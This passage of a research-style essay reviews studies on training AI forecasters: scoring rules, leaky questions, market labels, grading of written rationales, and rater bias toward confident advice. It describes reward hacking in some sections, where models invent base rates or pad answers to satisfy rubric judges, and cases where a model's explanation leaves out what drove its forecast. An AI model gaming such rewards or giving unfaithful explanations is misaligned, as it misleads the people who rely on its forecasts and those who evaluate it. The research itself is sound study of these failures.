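| Horizon | True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier loss | Questions needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.9% | 3.0% | 0.0008 | about 1,000 |
| 1 year | 21.5% | 11.5% | 0.010 | about 260 |
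| 5 years | 70.2% | 45.6% | 0.061 | about 50 |
| 10 years | 91.1% | 70.4% | 0.043 | about 30 |

Thirty ten-year questions would reveal a mistake that takes a thousand three-month questions to find, but the developer would have to wait ten years for the answers. Because each short question reveals so little, training on them gives almost the same reward to a model that estimates 3 percent as to one that estimates 6 percent.

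Short questions can still be useful for long-range forecasting. A model that had learned the monthly rate precisely could work out the ten-year figure if the rate stayed constant. But real risks rise and fall, and a three-month question provides little evidence about how they will change over a decade.

Average Brier scores also give little weight to skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are even bets and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the even bets scores about 0.125 (lower is better). Another forecaster, who knows only the 5 percent base rate for the rare events but cuts the loss on the even bets from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better score of about 0.1.

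Wrong labels make matters worse at low probabilities. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 percent in earlier work that used a search-based system to resolve questions. Suppose the system mislabels 3 percent of true "yes" answers and 3 percent of true "no" answers. An event with a true chance of 0.1 percent will then be recorded as "yes" about 3.1 percent of the time, so the forecast with the best expected score under a proper scoring rule will be about thirty times too high. Labels like these make it harder for a model to learn the difference between a one-in-a-thousand disaster and a one-in-fifty disaster.

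### Faults in questions about the past

A question about the past can reveal its answer by having resolved early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one existing test set and at least 10 percent in another could be answered this way, without forecasting. The clue can also point to "no". Suppose that in 2025 someone tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test date and assumes the question has resolved can rule out "yes". Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

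Questions that a model writes from later news have a different fault. One example asks whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of the questions in one news-based set are this specific, though they call the estimate subjective. To measure how much the wording gives away the answer, they trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions and gave it no news. It answered up to 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, where guessing would get 25 percent. When a better model wrote the questions, the figure fell to 55 percent, still more than twice the rate of guessing.

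Even when a question is well written, search results can leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returns the city's Institute of Virology, because the engine ranks old pages using what people came to care about later.

Models can also copy human forecasts. Starting in May 2023, people bet on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their bets in public. If a model can read those forecasts, matching the crowd's accuracy is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it.

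Finally, a test can reward a gamble on one hidden fact. Their example is a contest on a long series of coin flips. A hidden toss before the contest decides whether every flip has a two-thirds chance of heads or a two-thirds chance of tails. The honest forecast for each flip is 50 percent, which gets an average log score of −0.69 either way. A forecaster who gives heads a two-thirds chance every time averages −0.64 if the hidden toss favoured heads and −0.87 if it favoured tails. The mean of these is −0.75, so gambling is worse on average. But if one entrant bets on heads and another on tails, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster over a long contest.

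An election can act like the hidden toss, since it affects the answers to hundreds of questions about the following year. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble like this. A developer could still select one that does by testing many versions on the same year and keeping the top scorer. Testing over several separate periods would help, as long as the forecast dates change along with the resolution dates.

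They claim that models could have exploited these faults, perhaps without anyone intending it, which makes the published results hard to trust. They also say they have no proof that the faults inflated those results.

### Market prices as labels

A developer who does not want to wait for outcomes can reward a model for matching a prediction market's price. If the market puts an event at 30 percent, the loss is the squared difference between the model's forecast and 0.30. This label is available immediately, even for an event years away, and doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome. For an event with a true chance of 30 percent, a yes/no label has a variance of 0.21 while an accurate price has none, so training on prices is more stable.

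A model trained to match market prices minimizes its loss by reproducing them, so the market's accuracy limits its own, and it inherits any bias in the prices. Some trainers tried prices and then went back to real outcomes, because their models improved quickly on heavily traded questions but did poorly on other kinds. This is probably because heavily traded questions attract a lot of published commentary, so the model learns to find a good forecast and repeat it. Prices are also a weaker label for distant events, since traders have little reason to tie up money for years to correct mistaken prices.

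### OpenForecaster and questions written from news

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that people write too few prediction-market questions and that, because most are yes/no, poor reasoning still earns a reward about half the time. They trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, mostly on open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025.

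One language model wrote three candidate questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. A second model checked them, chose the best from each article and removed clues to the answer. More than 40 percent of the chosen questions contained the answer itself, despite instructions to avoid this. Of 745,000 candidates, 52,183 survived. Training a model on 30,000 raw questions, without this cleaning, made it worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the clues. This is direct evidence that leaks can do harm in training as well as in testing.

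OpenForecaster gives one answer and a probability q that it is correct. It scores 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. This score is proper, but it gives very little reward for attempting hard questions. A model with a 5 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.0025 if it guesses and reports that probability, and 0 if it declines to guess. When Chandak and colleagues used this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40 percent of questions. They then added one point for every correct answer, which raised the expected score for the same guess to 0.0525 without changing which probability is best to report. "Unknown" fell to about 4 percent of answers.

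On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model, though several large models gave more correct answers. In a separate set of 207 questions, accuracy rose from 21.7 to 33.3 percent on world news but stayed at 43.2 percent on sport. Only 20 of these questions were about world news, so the improvement there was about two more correct answers.

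Accuracy also fell each month from May to August for all the models tested. Chandak and colleagues see this as a sign that more distant events are harder to predict. But the models could read articles published up to a month before each question resolved, so the decline is better evidence of the effect of outdated background knowledge than of the difficulty of forecasting several months ahead.

The training did not carry over easily even between question formats. After training on 20,000 yes/no questions, the model's score on open-ended questions rose only from −0.009 to 0.004, compared with 0.086 after training on 20,000 open-ended ones. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve its yes/no forecasts on Metaculus. A mixture of both formats worked best overall. Calibration carried over better. OpenForecaster's stated confidence also became more reliable on tests of factual knowledge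 and science, which suggests it partly learned a general ability to estimate how often it is right.

Chandak and colleagues' only evidence about long horizons comes from yes/no questions that run as far as 2028. The answers aren't known, so the team tested whether the model's probabilities were logically consistent, for example whether the chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100 percent. Average violations fell by 44 percent on one measure and 19 percent on another. The size of this improvement is uncertain, because in its post about *OpenForecaster* the team reports much smaller reductions, 15 and 4 percent, and says that violations for opposites grew by 46 and 37 percent.

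The gain is also only in consistency. The forecaster in the coup example, who gives a 3 percent chance over three months and a 70 percent chance over ten years, is consistent, but both forecasts are wrong. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work in which more consistent models also forecast better, but researchers can measure that link only on questions that have already resolved.

### Evidence from longer horizons

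A direct test of transfer would be to train a model on questions that resolve within weeks, then score its forecasts on questions that take years to resolve. None of the teams that trained models on outcomes has reported such a test, so the evidence on transfer is indirect.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compares models trained for that task with GLM-5.3, a general model. A trained model with 30 billion parameters scored 56.4 at short horizons and 52.3 at long ones. GLM-5.3 scored 48.9 and 57.4, so it was worse at short horizons and better at long ones. The models differ in much besides the forecasting training, so this comparison can't show that the training caused the reversal, but it does show that the better model at short horizons can be the worse one at long horizons.

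Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a similar reversal across many models. They had AI players play FreeCiv, a strategy game about building empires, and stopped each game partway through. Language models read a report on the state of the game world and forecast quantities such as a country's treasury or population, giving five points of a probability distribution from low to high. The researchers scored these forecasts with a continuous version of the Brier score, which adds up the loss over every possible threshold.

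Across 28 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index forecast better at the shortest horizon (rank correlation +0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42). The interval around the second correlation, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero. The same crossover appeared in 1,339 real series of pre-vaccine measles cases, where the correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead.

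The pattern depends on growth that speeds up and then stops. More capable models are better at spotting the acceleration, and they raise their high estimates to match. This works until the epidemic peaks or the empire collapses. On simulated epidemics the correlation was −0.62, but on series with steady growth and a similar crash it was +0.61. Telling models what the numbers represented helped with COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilize prices when it forecast Brazil's inflation in the 1980s, but it followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

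On the game's yes/no questions, scored in the usual way, more capable models still did better, with a correlation of +0.45 at the long horizon, so a developer who tracked only that score would miss the problem. Merrill and colleagues did not test models trained on forecasting outcomes, but it is reasonable to infer that short questions would make models follow trends more closely, because most trends continue for a few weeks and a model that extends them earns the reward. The risk should be smaller for quantities that do not grow this way, and the researchers found no reversal for influenza.

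There is slightly more direct evidence about people. Long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has noted, but *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines an unusual set of precise ones. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and educated generalists gave probabilities that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders. The last of these forecasts became checkable in 2022.

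Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast the weapons questions better than the others did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, and they also beat a forecast that always gave the true average rate. On the border questions, specialists did about the same as the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast on the border questions as on the weapons questions. So long-range skill exists in at least one field, and accuracy lasted longer where the specialists knew something useful to begin with.

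Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is thin. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. All the successes on weapons came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so they had to round small risks up or down, and 65 percent of all forecasts were zero.

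Unlike the coup forecaster, these forecasters also understated how fast a constant risk adds up over time. Most who put the five-year chance at 10 percent or more gave lower figures for 10 and 25 years than a constant risk would imply. The proliferation specialists came closest to compounding the risk correctly.

Even 25 years of outcomes can reveal little about who judged the risk of nuclear war more accurately. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. No such attack occurred, so the specialists had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had occurred by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. The lower estimate scored better, but the outcome can't show which estimate was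 closer to the real risk.

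## Forecast explanations that convince graders without being accurate

A forecast usually has two parts, a probability and a written rationale. A developer can score the probability once the question resolves, for example with the Brier score. The rationale usually goes unscored, even though a minister deciding whether to act on a 35 percent chance of a coup will want reasons as well as a number. Reasons matter most on distant questions, where nobody can check the number in time.

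Training a forecasting model on graders' ratings of its rationales rewards whatever graders like to read. If the developer scores only the probability instead, nothing keeps the rationale consistent with how the model reached that probability. Researchers have found evidence of both problems, though the evidence for the first comes mainly from human forecasters and from models trained on other tasks.

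### What human raters reward

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities and could explain them in writing. The team kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes/no question and dropped those under ten words, which left 55,463 pairs of forecast and rationale. They measured accuracy by comparing each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it, which roughly corrects for question difficulty.

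In the final season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of the rationales from 1 to 5 without seeing the probabilities. They used a checklist from the tournament's training, which covered habits such as comparing the case with similar past ones. At least three people rated each of 5,190 rationales. The average rating correlated with accuracy at only .07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It correlated at .62 with length, measured as the square root of the word count. Length had almost no relationship to accuracy (−.03).

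Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, such as saying that something "will" happen, although it was the strongest single sign of a poor forecast in a statistical model that included all the features. Raters didn't agree much with one another either, with an average correlation of .33 between two people who had rated the same rationales.

A reward model trained on these ratings would mostly learn to give long answers high scores. Suppose a developer generated 1,000 rationales and kept the one with the highest rating. If these correlations held and the quantities followed bell curves, that rationale would be about 2 standard deviations longer than average but only 0.23 standard deviations more accurate.

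The low figure for accuracy is partly due to luck. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10 percent chance will still happen about one time in ten, so no measure can correlate strongly with the score of a single forecast. Even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only .13 with their scores on individual questions. Averaging over many forecasts removes much of the luck. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales each, average ratings correlated with overall accuracy at .40. So the ratings helped identify good forecasters but were of very little help in deciding which of their forecasts to trust.

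### Explanations scored by a model

Karvetski and colleagues also built an automatic alternative to human ratings. They described 60 reasoning patterns, such as using statistics from past cases, oversimplifying, or relying on gut feeling, and had GPT-4o score each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern. A statistical model then combined these scores into one. Across all 55,463 pairs, the combined score correlated with accuracy at .19, compared with .06 for older methods of text analysis. On the 5,190 rationales that people had rated, the correlation was .23, more than three times that of the human ratings.

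That comparison favours the markers. GPT-4o had the forecaster's probability and the human raters did not, and the marker with the largest positive weight was whether the forecast and the rationale agreed. The researchers had also fitted the combined score to outcomes from earlier seasons, while the raters had only a checklist. GPT-4o's training data included text from long after 2015, so it could have contained the outcomes of some of the questions.

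To address this worry, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same scoring, without refitting it, to 42,809 rationales from a later study whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The markers correlated with the accuracy of individual forecasts at .16, so knowing the answers in advance probably explains little of the original result. People's ratings of how helpful the rationales were correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy, at .19. The markers were still better at identifying good forecasters, at .46 against .33 for the ratings. Length was the strongest correlate of the human ratings, at .53.

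Rationales therefore contain information about accuracy, and both people and models can extract some of it. The markers are more useful for spotting weak forecasts than for finding the best ones. When the team sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score, accuracy rose steeply across the bottom three groups and was nearly flat across the other six. Keeping only the forecasts with the best marker scores did little to improve the crowd's combined forecast, especially when the team used the median, which already limits the effect of bad forecasts. A ministry could reasonably use the markers to decide which analyses need a second look.

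In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade the reasoning of AI forecasters on Prophet Arena, the sport-heavy forecasting test mentioned earlier. It scored the models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on their choice of sources, their use of evidence, how they combined it, whether the forecast followed from the reasoning, and how they treated uncertainty. The table compares the models' average reasoning scores with their Brier scores (lower is better).

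| Model | Reasoning score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| o3 | 3.81 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 3.73 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 3.61 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

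The rankings by reasoning score and Brier score mostly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, but there are exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o forecast almost equally well, but their reasoning scores were 3.57 and 2.79. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, didn't obviously favour itself, since it came eighth of eleven. The comparison is rough because the reasoning scores come from 100 events and the Brier scores from 1,367. The models also saw current market prices, so a model could get a good Brier score by staying close to the price, whatever explanation it gave.

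Yang and colleagues checked the judge by having people score 170 of the same explanations. The average difference between the judge's scores and the people's scores was under half a point, which shows that the judge rates explanations much as people do. But the tournament raters' scores closely followed length, so agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge can recognize accurate forecasting.

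Agreement between rankings of models is also weak evidence that the judge would make a good reward. More capable models probably both write better explanations and forecast better, which would produce the agreement in the table even if the explanations had no effect on the forecasts. Training compares several answers by the same model to the same question, so the judge would work as a reward only if the higher-rated answer contained the better forecast. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Karvetski and colleagues tested that.

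### When a marker becomes a reward

Karvetski and colleagues measured the markers in text that nobody had optimized to score well on them. Training a model on the markers would change the text, and the markers might then stop correlating with accuracy.

Suppose a model properly works out the base rate (the share of similar past cases in which the event occurred) for half of its answers. It mentions the base rate in 60 percent of those answers and makes one up in 10 percent of the rest. If an answer mentions a base rate, the chance that the base rate is real is 30 in 35, or 86 percent. Now suppose the developer rewards the mention. Inventing a base rate gets the same reward as finding one and takes less effort, so the model could learn to include one in every answer without doing any more work. That would be an example of the causal failure described in the first section, and the chance that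 a mentioned base rate is real would fall to 50 percent, the same as the chance that the model did the work for an answer picked at random.

A judge that reads only the text can't prevent a rationale from scoring well on false evidence. GPT-4o received the question, the resolution rules, the forecast and the rationale, but had no way to look up whether a cited figure was correct. A rationale with an invented but plausible history of failed ceasefires could score as well on statistical reasoning as one with the real history.

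The markers may also become less informative after training. Much of their value comes from catching crude faults, such as vague generalities and claims of certainty, which a model can remove by rewording its answer. Few answers would then contain these faults, so the markers would have to distinguish among reasonably good rationales, which they did poorly even before anyone optimized against them.

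A more hopeful possibility is that rewarding good reasoning habits would teach a model to reason well. In an experiment within the tournament, randomly chosen forecasters received training in probability, and their rationales then scored higher on statistical reasoning and the use of facts. Teaching the skill therefore produced more of its markers, at least in people. The experiment doesn't show whether rewarding those markers would teach the skill, and Karvetski and colleagues did not train a model on them.

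The closest evidence comes from work on rubric-based training, in which a model judge checks each answer against a rubric and the share of criteria it satisfies becomes the reward. A set of 60 reasoning patterns is essentially a rubric of this kind. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model this way on health and research questions and tracked quality with a measure not used in training. The rubric score kept rising, while the quality score rose and then fell. On the health questions the gap between them grew from 29 percent to as much as 44 percent, and on the research questions quality dropped 22 points from its peak. A judge that was merely too generous would have raised every score by a similar amount, so generosity alone can't explain why quality fell while the rubric score rose.

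Part of the problem was that judges gave credit for criteria an answer had not met. Better judges help with this, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that they do not solve the whole problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared overall quality without it. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of things the rubric left out, such as factual precision, relevance and brevity.

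A rubric for forecast rationales would have similar gaps. It might require a base rate, an argument against the forecast, and a statement of what would change the forecaster's mind. A model could include all three in every answer but choose a weak counterargument and say that only an unlikely event would change its mind. Adding criteria would close some gaps, but the developer would have to anticipate each gap.

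Researchers have proposed several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes some of the criteria at each training step, so a fixed template earns less reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants biases in a model judge to study how training exploits them. It lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the usual exploits, all of which would carry over easily to forecast explanations. None of this work lets the judge find out whether the forecast is right. The outcome eventually shows whether it was, which is a good reason to base the reward on the forecast probability.

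### When training scores only the number

A reward based only on the probability removes the incentive to write for a judge, but it still affects the explanation. If a forecast scores well, training makes the whole answer more likely, including the reasoning before the number, whether or not that reasoning was good.

Luck makes this worse because a careless forecast can get a better reward than a careful one. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance. In one attempt, the model reasons carefully and says 70 percent. In another, it misreads the evidence and says 90 percent. If the event happens, the Brier losses are 0.09 for the careful attempt and 0.01 for the careless one. If it doesn't happen, they are 0.49 and 0.81. The careful attempt's loss is 0.04 lower on average, but it is higher seven times in ten. Training needs many similar questions before this small average advantage outweighs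 the luck, and until then it often reinforces the worse argument.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) isolates the effect of this randomness with school-level maths problems whose answers lie between 0 and 100. In one version, the reward used the real answer. In another, the researchers treated the answer as a probability and replaced it with a random yes or no, so a problem whose answer was 30 became "yes" 30 percent of the time. Training on the random labels rarely beat training that rewarded only the correct output format, and the noise usually did harm. Training on the real answers was better by about four standard deviations.

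This seems to conflict with Bereket and Leskovec's experiment, in which a model recovered hidden probabilities from single outcomes. The results probably differ because their artificial questions gave the model about 500 outcomes from which to learn each probability, while each maths problem had its own answer. Real political questions fall somewhere in between, since ceasefires are similar but not identical.

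In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate a team's probability of winning at any point in an American football game, using the betting market for comparison. Rewarding the model according to who won failed because each result was a noisy label and because training corrupted the written reasoning, which became incoherent and stopped supporting the forecasts. The gibberish that Turtel and colleagues had to filter out in 2025 looks like an extreme case of the same problem. A filter can easily catch gibberish, but it would miss a fluent argument that doesn't support its conclusion.

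Singh and colleagues' fix has two parts. To reduce the noise, they replaced the result of the game with the share of past games in which teams in the same situation went on to win. If that share is 62 percent, the model scores best by forecasting 62 percent, whoever wins. To protect the reasoning from the training signal, they either had the model give a probability directly, without reasoning, or used a gradient mask, which applies the signal only to the part of the answer that contains the probability. With direct prediction, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a leading general model that had received no special training. With the mask, the model's forecast still followed from its reasoning.

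The fix depends on having plenty of comparable past cases. Football has thousands of similar situations, but a ministry asking about a particular coup has perhaps a few dozen loosely similar cases, and choosing which ones count takes judgment. The model also learns little from the reward beyond what the historical table contains. A simple table-based estimator got the same Brier score as the trained model, and Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information from the game. A reward based on market prices has the same limit.

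A mask also can't improve the reasoning. It keeps the explanation roughly as good as the original model's, and in principle it can fail to do even that, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the probability, and changing them for one can affect the other.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes a related method that separately rewards the reasoning when the final answer is correct and the stated confidence when it is well calibrated. This suits mathematics, where a correct answer is decent evidence that the working was sound. A single political outcome is much weaker evidence about the argument behind a forecast, so it is less clear how to reward the reasoning.

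### Testing whether an explanation matches its forecast

A fluent, sensible explanation can leave out what drove the forecast. One way to check is to change the evidence and see whether the forecast and the explanation change together. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis had trained to forecast using outcome-based rewards. The model answered questions after reading news articles.

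In one test, the researchers removed the articles one at a time and compared the model's new answers with its answers to the original prompt. They measured changes in the reasoning by overlap in wording, allowing for the normal variation between repeated answers. Across 1,303 removals, changes in the forecast and changes in the reasoning were only weakly correlated (rank correlation about 0.22). In 460 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of these (23 percent), the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation.

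Some of those 107 cases may be noise, because each forecast was an average of three answers, and such an average can shift by 5 points by chance. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since a small change in wording can reverse an argument. The test gives a rough idea of how often an article affects a forecast without visibly affecting its explanation.

In another test, Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions and added each article to the prompt for its question. In 81.2 percent of cases, the forecast followed the misleading article and the explanation cited it. In 14.7 percent, the explanation mentioned the article but the forecast did not follow it. In only 12 cases, or 2.5 percent, the forecast followed the article and the explanation did not mention it.

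This model was fairly open about what misled it, but it judged evidence poorly, treating almost any plausible article as strong evidence. Someone reading the explanation would see which article mattered, but would need an independent reason to doubt it. The two tests aren't directly comparable because their percentages have different bases, and because a planted article is probably more conspicuous than one of several real articles reporting similar things.

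To find a better guide than the model's own text, Sarfati and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally, to predict whether the model's answer would be right. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did, but it was better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093. Answers with a stated confidence of 93 percent were right 70 percent of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 75 percent were right 44 percent of the time.

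The probe also detected changes that the explanation left out. Over both tests, its reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84 percent of cases, and in 78.5 percent of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. It can indicate that something has shifted, but not which article caused the shift or why, so the researchers overstate what it does when they call it a lie detector. Training it requires questions with known answers. It was also less reliable on news from a source outside its training, where its calibration error rose to 0.140, although the error of the stated confidence was higher, at 0.178.

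Sarfati and colleagues report these evidence tests only for the trained forecaster, so the tests can't show how much of the mismatch came from outcome training and how much was already in the original model.

They also tested how much the reasoning contributes to the forecast by making a larger, 32-billion-parameter Eternis model answer without reasoning. On 67 percent of the main test questions, this immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same either way. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4 percent of the time and to the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time.

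This model's written reasoning was often closer to a justification of an answer it would have given anyway than to a record of how it reached one. Karvetski and colleagues note that human rationales can have the same fault, because people also explain judgments after making them. But a user can rerun a model's forecast several times without a particular article and see whether the number moves. For this model, that would often be a better way to find out what mattered than reading the explanation.

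## Why people rate confident and fluent advice too highly

Most people rate a language model's advice by reading it and deciding whether it seems good. Few rerun the model without one of its sources to see how that source affected the answer. The forecasting tournament showed that longer answers get higher ratings. A confident tone and agreement with the rater's own view can also raise ratings, even when the advice is no more accurate.

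### Why confidence usually means something

Confidence is a sensible thing to look for in advisers who have to live with their mistakes. Suppose an adviser who sounds certain gains 1 point of reputation if the advice proves right and loses 9 if it proves wrong, while a hedged answer leaves the adviser's reputation unchanged. The adviser then benefits from sounding certain only when the advice has more than a 90 percent chance of being right, so a listener can infer a lot from a confident tone. If the penalty falls to 1 point, the threshold drops to 50 percent. With no penalty, the adviser gains by sounding certain whatever the odds.

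Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, tested whether listeners penalise confident advisers who turn out to be wrong. Participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person, and were more likely to follow the confident one. After learning that the advice was wrong, they trusted the unconfident person more than the confident one. People who had followed an adviser because he seemed competent reduced their trust less than people who had followed one because he seemed confident.

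A language model faces almost no penalty when its confident advice turns out to be wrong. Raters in RLHF normally score an answer before any result is known, and a user who later finds that the advice failed has no easy way to lower the score. The company may lose customers if its model is often wrong, but that loss comes slowly and isn't tied to any particular answer.

### Two advisers who are right equally often

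People tend to overrate confidence even in human advisers. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They assumed that he knew more and had made more correct calls, a shortcut that Price and Stone call the confidence heuristic.

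Rating confident advice too highly can lead to bad decisions. Suppose advisers A and B make the same recommendations and are right 70 percent of the time, but A always claims to be 95 percent sure and B always says 70 percent. Most raters who see a single conversation would probably prefer A, who sounds surer. Now suppose a minister is considering an operation that is worth the risk only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of success. After hearing A, the minister would go ahead, but after hearing B, the minister would rightly hold back.

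Seeing how one recommendation turns out doesn't help much. If it succeeds, A's Brier loss is 0.0025 and B's is 0.09. If it fails, A loses 0.9025 and B loses 0.49. A therefore gets the better score 70 percent of the time. On average, though, A loses

0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725,

and B loses 0.21, so B is better by 0.0625.

A stays ahead as long as fewer than 17.5 percent of the recommendations fail. The chance of that is 17 percent after five results, 11 percent after twenty and 2 percent after fifty. By the usual statistical conventions, an evaluator would need about 105 results to detect the difference. If A and B advised on different questions, the evaluator would need about 400 results from each, because one of them might have had easier questions. Few raters will ever see that many results for advice on a treaty or an industrial policy.

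### When listeners punish overconfidence

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied how learning about an adviser's accuracy affects the adviser's credibility. They asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who was either accurate or inaccurate and either very confident (95 percent on average) or unconfident (30 percent). When participants learned the true weights after each guess, they rated the confident, inaccurate adviser least credible, at 2.23, compared with 2.84 for the unconfident, inaccurate one. Confidence slightly raised the accurate advisers' ratings.

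In a second experiment with 377 people, some participants never learned the true weights. They rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20), and the advisers' accuracy made no difference to these ratings. They also moved their estimates 93 percent of the way towards a confident adviser's, but only 60 percent of the way towards an unconfident one's. This condition is the closest to rating a model's strategic advice, because the rater has no results to check the advice against.

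How people express confidence also matters. In the experiments in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants initially preferred overconfident advisers and collaborators to cautious ones. After seeing poor results, they turned against those who had stated their confidence in words. They still preferred those who had shown it only through manner, such as posture or tone of voice, unless the manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since a loud voice doesn't show whether the speaker was 60 or 95 percent sure.

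A model can write in an authoritative style without ever giving a probability. If readers respond to that style as they do to a speaker's firm voice, it will impress them at first but be hard to hold against the model if the advice turns out to be wrong. A client can avoid some of this by asking for a probability, which at least makes the claim possible to score.

### Confident errors in AI answers

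In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how a language model's tone affects the people who rate it. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected 1,500 answers to requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers checked each answer for various kinds of error. To verify the crowd workers' judgments, the researchers carefully marked a smaller set themselves, with 300 examples for each kind of error.

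The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. The bias was clearest with cautious answers, which the crowd workers thought contained more factual errors than ordinary answers. By the researchers' count they contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. A model that hedged would therefore have received lower accuracy ratings even though it made fewer errors.

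Raters who gave a single overall score put little weight on facts. In a related experiment with 900 answers, a refusal to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also let their view of one quality affect their rating of another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question, which should have lowered its score for relevance but not for accuracy. The raters marked it down for factual errors too, although its facts were no worse.

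Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity of language at 0.53. These correlations don't show how much of the preference is a mistake, because better answers may also sound more confident and use more complex language. By the researchers' own marking, the more complex answers did contain fewer factual errors. Sah and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where advisers expressed the confidence they felt, confidence often went with accuracy, though the link was sometimes weak or absent.

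A rater with no time to check the facts can reasonably give some credit to fluent and confident answers. But a confident tone, like the mention of a base rate, may stop being informative once training rewards it.

### Agreement with the rater

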